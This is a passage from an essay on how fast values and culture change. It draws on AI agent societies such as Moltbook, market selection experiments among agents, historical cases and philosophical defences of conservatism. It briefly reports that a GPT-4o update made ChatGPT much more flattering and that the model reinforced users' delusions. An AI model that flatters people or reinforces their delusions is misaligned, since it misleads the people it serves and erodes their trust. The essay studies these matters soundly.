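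In tests of two models that are now long out of date, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs, while those running on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five. In the three runs where Claude agents became more cooperative, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. A small difference at the start may therefore have decided the outcome, although five runs are too few to be sure.

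It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will rise even if the survivors are chosen at random.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in a market experiment from October 2026, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt.

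Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37 to 10 per cent in a market that charged for every token (the word fragments in which models write) but did not penalise mistakes. By then the instructions in that market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator", which discouraged agents from working through the problem.

The neutral condition removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs this could be chance, but rewriting alone may have produced about half of the 57-point rise in the first market. The collapse in the second market is clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy fell even though rewriting seems, if anything, to have pushed it up.

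That collapse took only about two and a half generations, since the market replaced about two agents a round, or fifty in all, in a population of twenty. At 25 years a human generation, that would be about sixty years, whereas a norm that spreads among humans through a 10 per cent advantage in family size takes about 1,200. Hanson's hope that AIs might restore selection pressure therefore looks realistic, but the pressure favours whatever the market pays for, and these buyers paid for short answers that turned out to be wrong.

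Selection can also work without bankruptcies. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people who each chose an AI model and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. When people copied higher earners and the agents played in large groups, selfish agents took over and total earnings were low. Balinese farmers who copied their most successful neighbours did much better, but a farmer there could not prosper for long by ignoring everyone else's planting dates, whereas an agent in these games gains by letting others contribute.

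### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that the activity of about 185,000 agents there followed many of the statistical patterns of human forums. For example, a few posts received most of the attention.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found little evidence that the forum's agents influenced one another. An agent's later posts became no more like its upvoted posts than they did when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what the agent wrote afterwards. The forum's average content stabilized within days, but individual agents did not move towards that average, and none stayed influential for long.

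*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes more sociable behaviour. Most of the larger communities had recognisable posting habits. When automated posts about a digital token flooded the site, agents elsewhere objected. About a third of the 886 posts discussing the flood were complaints. These complaints come closer to enforcing a norm than anything reported from the wiki.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most popular post, but this is weaker evidence. Comments on Moltbook peaked in early February, so an agent's most popular post may often have come before most of its other posts. They also found that agents drifted away from their own profile descriptions within a week, with a similarity score falling from 0.509 to 0.476. But a typical post scored about 0.49 against a randomly chosen agent's description, so agents' posts barely matched their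 own descriptions to begin with.

The findings from the wiki and Moltbook may be more consistent than they seem. On the wiki, agents copied the text in front of them as they wrote. On Moltbook, Li and colleagues looked for influence that lasted after an agent had moved on to something else. Perhaps agents conform easily to the text in view but keep little of it afterwards. If so, their culture depends heavily on what the next agent reads.

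Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no true society of AI agents exists yet. They would expect one to have many members that pursue their own goals and make their own decisions under shared rules over a long time. Moltbook's agents mostly follow a checklist, and the wiki's agents were gone within hours. Agents with lasting memories and interests to defend could influence one another much more.

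### Three clocks

AI culture can change on three timescales, set by the session, the shared record and the model version. A session lasts minutes or hours, and whatever an agent picks up is lost at the end unless the agent or its operator saves it. A shared record, such as a wiki, lasts as long as somebody keeps it. The wiki's moderator eventually deleted almost everything, but a typical page stayed up for about fifteen days, as long as 180 consecutive two-hour sessions. A model version usually lasts for months, and the tendencies it acquired in training are present in every session.

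The 2,100-year figure counts each session as a generation, but lasting values seem to depend mainly on the model version. If a developer released a new version every six months, ten years would contain twenty versions, as many generations as humans have in 500 years. That is still fifty times the human pace. But a developer who trains and tests each version can choose its values more deliberately than a crowd of agents copying usernames, so the change in values need not be drift.

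Agent culture can also affect later models, because developers train models on text from the internet, which now includes text by agents. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training a small model on 232,000 Moltbook posts lowered its score on a truthfulness test from 37 to as low as 19 per cent. Training on the same amount of text from Reddit, where people write the posts, lowered the score to about 21 per cent, so little of the drop in this experiment was specific to agent culture.

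### Would human values follow?

Human values could follow agent culture if people took advice from the agents or had to live with arrangements the agents had settled among themselves. The wiki's labels, such as "#4", would have little effect either way, because nobody's idea of a good life depends on them.

Suppose AI agents book medical appointments for most people in a city, and they settle on a convention of giving a cancelled slot to whichever agent answers first. Patients who phone for themselves lose out, although nobody has decided that speed should count for more than need. If the convention lasts ten years, people may come to think it fair, and children will grow up knowing nothing else.

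If the agents changed the convention every day, people would find it confusing but would have no time to get used to any version. Very fast change in agent culture may therefore affect human values less than somewhat slower change that keeps going in one direction. In the DeepMind model, too, people trailed only slightly behind conditions that kept reversing. The market experiment is more worrying than the wiki in this respect, because selection kept pushing in the same direction.

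### Who could steer it

De Marzo and colleagues warn that early writers could steer a population of agents like the one on the wiki without access to the models. Someone who writes on a page first sets the pattern the others will copy, and this could work for factual claims as well as labels.

Their own equation suggests that such influence fades, at a rate that depends on the model's habits. Even an agent that saw only "#4" on a page wrote "R4" about 5 per cent of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14 per cent of the time. If *a* and *b* are these minimum rates for two competing forms, and *s* is the share of form A among the uses in view, then

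chance of writing A = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*

If new text repeatedly replaces all the old text in view, A's share moves on average towards *a* / (*a* + *b*), wherever it began, and each replacement closes a fraction *a* + *b* of the gap. For labels coined on the wiki, *a* + *b* averaged 0.09, so half of an early writer's influence would remain after about seven replacements. For habits such as capitalisation, it averaged 0.28, so half would remain after about two. The influence lasts longer on a page that keeps its old text, because the early writer's words stay in view.

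Population size also matters. Anagnou and Salge discuss experiments by Flint and colleagues in which agents earn points for choosing the same word as a partner. Small populations settle on different words in different runs. Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In populations above it, the model's trained-in preferences decide the outcome, so the developer may have more lasting influence than any early writer.

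An operator who controls the instructions can act faster than either, and faster than a legislature could change the habits of a city. Moltbook's agents were set up to fetch an instruction file every half hour and follow it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that a redesign of this file in March halved the number of daily posts. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in their checklist.

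The same power lets people correct agent culture quickly, if someone is watching. A moderator can delete a page, and an operator can rewrite the instructions before the next session. But the public learned about the wiki only on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the agents had stopped writing. If the agents had kept going, they could have run nearly 900 consecutive two-hour sessions in that time, and outside critics would have had no say in any of them, even if the agents had been spreading something worse than labels.

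## What the cases share, and whether speed itself is objectionable

The wiki's agents replaced one fashion with another overnight, while the kibbutzim took about thirty years to give up communal sleeping. The cases also differ in who decided, how soon the effects appeared and whether people could go back.

| Case | How fast | Who chose | Feedback delay | Reversible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
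| Compressed century (imagined) | 100 years of events in 10 | Nobody chose the pace | About 20 years for upbringing | Often not | Unknown |
| Steel axes, Yir Yoront | About 20 years | Missionaries gave, people accepted | Short for authority, decades for beliefs | No | Older men lost authority, beliefs adapted |
| The Manus | Under 10 years | Paliau and his followers | Days for the 1947 prophecy, years for the rest | Partly | Mostly good, with two cults |
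| Footbinding, Ting Hsien | About 20 years, after 30 of organised argument | Parents, amid campaigns, bans and new markets | Days for pain, 10 years or more for marriage | Only for later daughters | Good, but hard on women already bound |
| Same-sex marriage, US | 28 years from 12 to 59 per cent support | Voters, judges and millions of separate adults | About 20 years for children | Yes | Good so far |
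| Kibbutz children's houses | About 30 years to abandon | Founders, later parents by vote | One night for fear, 20 years or more for adult life | The rule, but not the childhoods | Most adults fine, a minority perhaps harmed |
| Rice planting in Bali | A few years | The government | Soon for pests, about 10 years for the collapse | Yes | Harvests collapsed, old schedules returned |
| Emancipation, West Indies | One day in Antigua, 4 years elsewhere | Parliament and colonial assemblies | Days for public order, decades for wages and land | In law, yes | Freedom without revolt, no clear gain from delay |
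| AI advisers | Minutes per person, 2 days for the GPT-4o update | Researchers or a company | Days for flattery, perhaps years for effects on children | The model, but not users' decisions | Most measured shifts faded |
| Model of assistants | Set by the researchers | Nobody | Left out | Shocks fade | Assistants doubled the lag |
| AI agents' wiki | One week | Nobody | No feedback | Yes, a moderator deleted it | Labels changed |

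In these ten cases, speed does not separate the good outcomes from the bad. Antigua freed 30,000 people in a day, and that change went far better than Bali's change of planting schedule, which took several years. Ten cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion, though, especially since people tend to write about unusually dramatic changes.

The quick changes that went well mostly ended a harm that people could already see, and they came after decades of argument. Continuous planting and the children's houses were new arrangements whose effects nobody had observed. The Manus are an exception. They adopted a largely new way of life within ten years and did fairly well, perhaps because they could still argue about it in public.

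In nearly every case, people could reverse a rule more easily than they could undo its effects on those who had lived under it. A kibbutz could vote to send its children home at night, but the vote could not change the upbringing of adults who had slept in the children's house.

The cases differ most in how long people took to correct a mistake once its harm was visible. OpenAI took days, Balinese officials about ten years and the kibbutzim several decades. The delay depended heavily on whether the people who saw the harm had the power to end it. For example, slower change would not have helped Balinese farmers much unless officials had also listened to them.

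### Two histories at different speeds

In these comparisons, speed matters as a possible cause of harm. To test whether speed is bad in itself, we have to imagine a fast change without any of the effects that speed usually has.

Suppose a country takes sixty years to give up the idea that a wife should obey her husband. People argue, some couples try living as equals, and their children grow up and describe what it was like. In a second history, the same events happen in the same order and for the same reasons, but they take six years because everyone thinks, talks and ages ten times as fast. Each person experiences as much time to reconsider as before, and the country ends up with the same view of marriage in both histories.

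It is hard to name anything the second country lacks. Its people would notice that the seasons pass slowly, since a winter would feel two and a half years long. If the seasons sped up as well, it would be unclear how the two histories differed. So Hanson seems to be right about clock time, and the calendar pace matters only for what it prevents or causes.

Now suppose that minds speed up tenfold but bodies age at the old rate. A life of eighty years then contains eight hundred years of experience. People still deliberate about each change as much as before, but each person lives through ten times as many changes. If an old woman in this country has lost something, it can't be the time she needed to deliberate. Philosophers who defend existing things and traditions offer several accounts of what she might have lost.

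### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, sometimes even when we know that something more valuable could replace it. Burke, by contrast, respected old customs because they probably work. In a passage that Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He thinks this person treats the statue as a mere container for beauty.

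According to Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the bias gives an existing thing extra weight, and a replacement must be better by more than that weight. If a way of life is worth 100 and the extra weight is 20, Cohen would accept a replacement worth 130 but not one worth 115. The bias protects only things of value, so it gives no support to slavery or footbinding. Bader asks why there should be no matching bias against existing bad things. With such a bias, people might keep swapping a bad arrangement for a slightly worse one, because the existing one would always look worse than it was.

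On Cohen's view, loss is objectionable at any pace, and one large change is sometimes easier to justify than a series of small ones. Suppose ten reforms would each improve a way of life by 10. If each reform counts as a replacement, the rule blocks the first one and the series never starts, but a single reform worth 100 would pass. Cohen could reply that a small reform alters a way of life without replacing it, just as a college can change one rule a year and remain the same college. But that reply depends on the size of the changes rather than their speed, since the college could make small changes quickly.

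Sometimes people can't prevent a replacement and can only choose its date. If values are bound to change, a debate about pace is about that choice. Bader finds it unclear whether Cohen would say that cherishing the old thing means delaying its end, or that respect for its successor means being indifferent to the date.

Bader also raises a problem for Cohen's theory that gives anyone who accepts the theory some reason to take time over choosing a replacement. Suppose replacements worth 115 and 130 are both available, and a hasty society picks the first. Once the first exists, Cohen's rule gives it extra weight. Moving to the second would gain only 15, which is too little to outweigh this, so under the rule, the society should keep the first.

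The theory is less helpful after a hasty change. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. The college could then reverse all this at once. Cohen would surely want the old college back, but a bias towards what exists now favours the record label.

Nebel contrasts this with Samuel Scheffler's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. Valuing something involves becoming attached to it, and we can't be attached to something that doesn't exist yet. The fellows of All Souls would presumably still be attached to the old college the morning after the change, since it would take time to grow fond of the label.

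Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to keep what people are attached to because breaking an attachment hurts. This gives slow change an advantage. When a custom fades through cohort replacement, the people who loved it can die before it disappears, so few people have to give up anything they care about. A change within ten years breaks attachments in millions of living adults. But this reason to prefer slow change is still instrumental, because it rests on pain. Quigley adds that people become attached to things of fairly neutral value, so their pain is poor evidence that the old custom was good.

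In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) suggests that treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake can explain many of Cohen's cases. If so, constant replacement could prevent this kind of value from forming. A festival that a town replaces after three years never acquires much of a history. But in the country where everyone lives ten times as fast, three hundred years' worth of festivals would fit into thirty calendar years, and there is no obvious reason they should count for less.

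### Tradition and growing old

Scheffler has also asked why people value traditions. In the excerpts collected in the University of Notre Dame's *Scheffler*, he says we are "homeless in time", because we can return to a house but not to a past day. A man who orders the same coffee and pastry at the same café every morning makes a small part of each day his own. A tradition extends this beyond a single life. Its participants receive something from the dead and pass it on, which makes them members of what Scheffler calls a custodial chain.

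Such a chain depends on how much changes between one generation and the next. If norms about family life change every three years, a grandmother may have little to pass on that her granddaughter can use. But a tradition can survive changes in other parts of life. A family can go on lighting candles every Friday evening even as jobs, laws and machines change. People can also make new traditions out of old ones, as they did at Edward River with the house opening.

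Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, argues that Scheffler's reasons do not show that it is rational to value tradition for its own sake. A shared day of rest, for example, is useful because everyone takes it together. Traditions also preserve experience, but Kumar points out that people often face situations with no precedent, and old experience helps them only if it improves their judgement now. If Kumar is right, traditions will become less useful as guides when change gets faster. We could regret that, but it would be odd to slow change just to keep old advice relevant.

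A more personal loss comes when people no longer understand the world they are growing old in. The Austrian writer Jean Améry wrote about this in the 1960s, when he was in his fifties. O'Byrne (2016), in *Améry, Arendt, and the Future of the World*, retells his story of a woman, also in her fifties, who is unhappy with the new season's clothes. She would rather have an outfit she wore when she was young, but it looks ludicrous in her photo album. When she looks away from the photograph and remembers wearing the outfit, the new fashions seem grotesque instead. Améry thought that people's work and values also come to belong to a world that has gone, through many small changes and without anyone attacking them.

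Améry had also lost a world suddenly. In 1938 Nazi flags appeared in the Austrian countryside, and former schoolmates and neighbours became informers or bullies. O'Byrne compares that loss with ageing, but calls only the loss of 1938 unjust, because ageing happens to everyone who lives long enough. The suddenness does not explain the injustice, since Améry's neighbours would have wronged him just as much if they had taken twenty years to turn on him.

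Growing old in a world one understands has value. An old man who understands his grandchildren's morals can advise them, apologise properly and tell whether they are teasing him. He may also simply want to feel at home, and he could miss that even if every change had been wise and well argued. So a lot of change within one lifetime can be bad for people for reasons unrelated to uncorrected mistakes.

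How large that harm would be depends on whether people keep learning. Améry thought that a person's self becomes fixed well before death. If he is right, the old woman with eight hundred years of experience might be a stranger in her own country for seven hundred of them, whereas she might feel quite at home if she had kept changing her mind along with her neighbours. Surveys suggest that adults seldom revise their moral views, which supports Améry's view. Even so, people's interest in feeling at home can't weigh much against serious wrongs. Some old planters in Antigua probably never understood the world after slavery ended there in 1834, but that was no reason to keep anyone enslaved.

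### The reversal test

People may also object to faster change simply because they are used to the present pace. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, review evidence for this kind of bias. When researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among several combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of those with very reliable power chose the service they already had, as did 58 per cent of those with much less reliable power. Only about 6 per cent in each group chose what the other group had.

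Bostrom and Ord devised their test for people who object to safely making everyone more intelligent but would not want to make everyone less so. It applies to anything that could increase or decrease by degrees. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, we ask whether a decrease would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is about the best, since few possible levels can be better than those on either side.

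The pace of value change is also a matter of degree. At half the actual pace, American support for same-sex marriage would have taken 56 years to rise as far as it did in 28. Someone who would regret that slower change, but also objects to anything faster than today's pace, has to explain why today's pace is better than either. Hanson doesn't need to explain this, because he thinks modern culture already changes too fast.

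The test is less informative about the speeds that people fear from AI. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is weaker for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Suppose existing wrongs do 20 units of harm at today's pace, and doubling the pace halves that harm because each wrong ends sooner. Also suppose that values that poorly fit people's conditions do 1 unit of harm at today's pace, and that this harm grows with the square of the pace, roughly as in the DeepMind model.

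| Pace | Harm from old wrongs | Harm from poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 0.25 | 40.25 |
| Today's | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Double | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Ten times | 2 | 100 | 102 |

With these invented numbers, a person could consistently want change to happen twice as fast and dread it happening ten times as fast. The example also favors faster change by assuming that change ends wrongs without creating new ones.

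Bostrom and Ord also allow a defence of the status quo based on transition costs. For example, switching from American units to the metric system might cause more disruption than it is worth, even though the metric system is better. They think people exaggerate such disruption, because a society goes through it once and keeps the benefit permanently. This reply fails if the next change comes too soon. Suppose a new norm causes 5 units of disruption and brings 1 unit of benefit a year while it lasts. People gain 20 units overall if it lasts 25 years, but lose 2 if another norm replaces it after three. The benefit is permanent only if each new norm keeps what was good about the last.

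Risk could also justify keeping the status quo, but only if the expected losses from change exceed the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of early human ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could hardly have foreseen literature or music. People today may be just as bad at imagining what better values would bring, so ignorance does not automatically favour caution.

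Bostrom and Ord's second test accounts for such costs and risks. In it, a poison in the water will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent treatment can offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison clears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

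For value change, suppose people start living much longer, so cohort replacement slows and values change at half the old pace. AI tools for public debate then restore the old pace. If lifespans later return to normal, keeping the tools would make values change at twice the old pace. Some people would want the country to give the tools up, perhaps because schools and courts could not keep up, and this is not absurd in the way that poisoning the water is. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar answer about height. They would understand taking growth hormone to stop everyone from shrinking, and stopping once the cause of the shrinking had gone, because buildings and clothes suit people of the present height.

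### Losses too slow to notice

Slow change can be worse than fast change, because people may not notice it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation takes the world it first knew as normal, so it underestimates how much has been lost. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* gives an example from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Of the older fishermen who worked with beach nets, 73 per cent recognised that one species of shark was overfished, while beginners believed it had always been rare there.

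Baselines can also shift within a few years. Kerlin (2019) reports that Frances Moore and colleagues found people judge whether weather is normal by roughly the past two to eight years. In Twitter posts, the researchers saw people stop remarking on unusual temperatures that kept coming back. However, National Geographic's *2024 was the hottest year ever* notes that the evidence is much better for shifts between generations than within a lifetime, and that other research finds Americans growing more worried about extreme heat.

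If people compare the present with the recent past, how much change they notice depends on its speed. Suppose they compare each year's temperature with the average of the previous five years. If the temperature rises steadily, that average equals the temperature three years earlier. A rise of three degrees over a century then never feels like more than 0.09 degrees, while the same rise over ten years feels like 0.9 degrees.

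Values may work the same way. If employers started reading all their workers' private messages tomorrow, it would cause an uproar. If they began with delivery drivers and added one group every five years, each new group might find it normal. When the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT much more flattering, people noticed within days, but the milder tendency to reinforce delusions had lasted for some time.

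People who notice a change can't always stop it, as Améry couldn't in 1938. Sudden change can also provoke resistance to a real improvement, which might succeed if it were introduced more slowly. So shifting baselines weaken the idea that slow change gives people a chance to object, but they don't show that fast change is better. Keeping records would help more than changing the pace. A young fisherman who could read his grandfather's catch books would know that the sharks had once been common.

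### Carlsmith's answer to Hanson

Slow change in values is little comfort if the result is terrible. Hanson says that human values would drift a long way even without AI, mostly for reasons other than reflection. Carlsmith asks what would follow if this drift made our distant descendants as alien to us as "paperclippers", imaginary AIs that care only about making paperclips. These descendants would build a world with nothing in it that we could value, even after careful thought. He thinks this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to seek more influence over how human values drift, rather than a reason to relax about AI.

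Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad the process that produced them didn't produce someone else. Creatures that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we hadn't stopped them. He thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, if they understood everything. On one traditional view, Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

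Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. But if they would be horrified, it would not reassure them that the change took 2,400 years, because the slow pace would only have delayed the result they dreaded.

That time is worth something, because a good society that decays at a steady rate into a worthless one has on average half its original value on the way down. A decline over 300 years contains the equivalent of 150 good years, while a decline over 10 years contains 5. The slower decline also gives people more chances to stop it, but they would have to recognise it and be able to act, and on Hanson's account of how values change, they mostly would not.

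Carlsmith wants to leave room for people's values to change in ways they would endorse on reflection, rather than fix their present values forever. He also thinks that influencing which people come to exist is different from brainwashing them. If a boulder is about to press a button that will create a paperclipper, diverting it to a button that creates a person with decent values alters nobody's mind. He remains uneasy about this much control, and thinks Hanson is right to raise the issue.

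### What each objection needs

Suppose a company changes what its AI tutors teach children about obeying their parents. Parents might object for several reasons, and slowing the change would address only some of them.

Some parents may complain that nobody asked them. This objection is about choice, and it would be just as strong if the company secretly phased in the new teaching over thirty years. A vote among parents would largely answer it, even if the change then happened overnight, although the children would still have had no say.

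Other parents may think the new teaching is wrong. They object to the direction of change, as Carlsmith does when he imagines values drifting towards paperclips. A delay would protect some children in the meantime, but these parents want the company to abandon the teaching. If the new teaching were clearly better, for example because it told children they could refuse to keep a parent's abuse secret, a delay would do harm, as it did to apprentices in the West Indies.

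A parent who loved the old way of raising children may regret its loss even if the new one is better. Cohen's argument supports her and requires only that something valuable disappears. A grandfather who can no longer follow how his family talks about duty has a different complaint, which depends on how much changes within his lifetime. He would still have that complaint even if he had voted for every change and could in principle have reversed them all.

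The speed argument applies to parents who don't know whether the new teaching is good. They need to see its effects before it becomes too hard to change or harms too many children. A vote would not give them that knowledge. Being able to restore the old tutors would help later children, but not those who had already grown up with the new teaching. Trying the new teaching in a few towns first would help these parents more than spreading the same change evenly over ten years, because most of the country's children would still have the old tutors when the first results came in.
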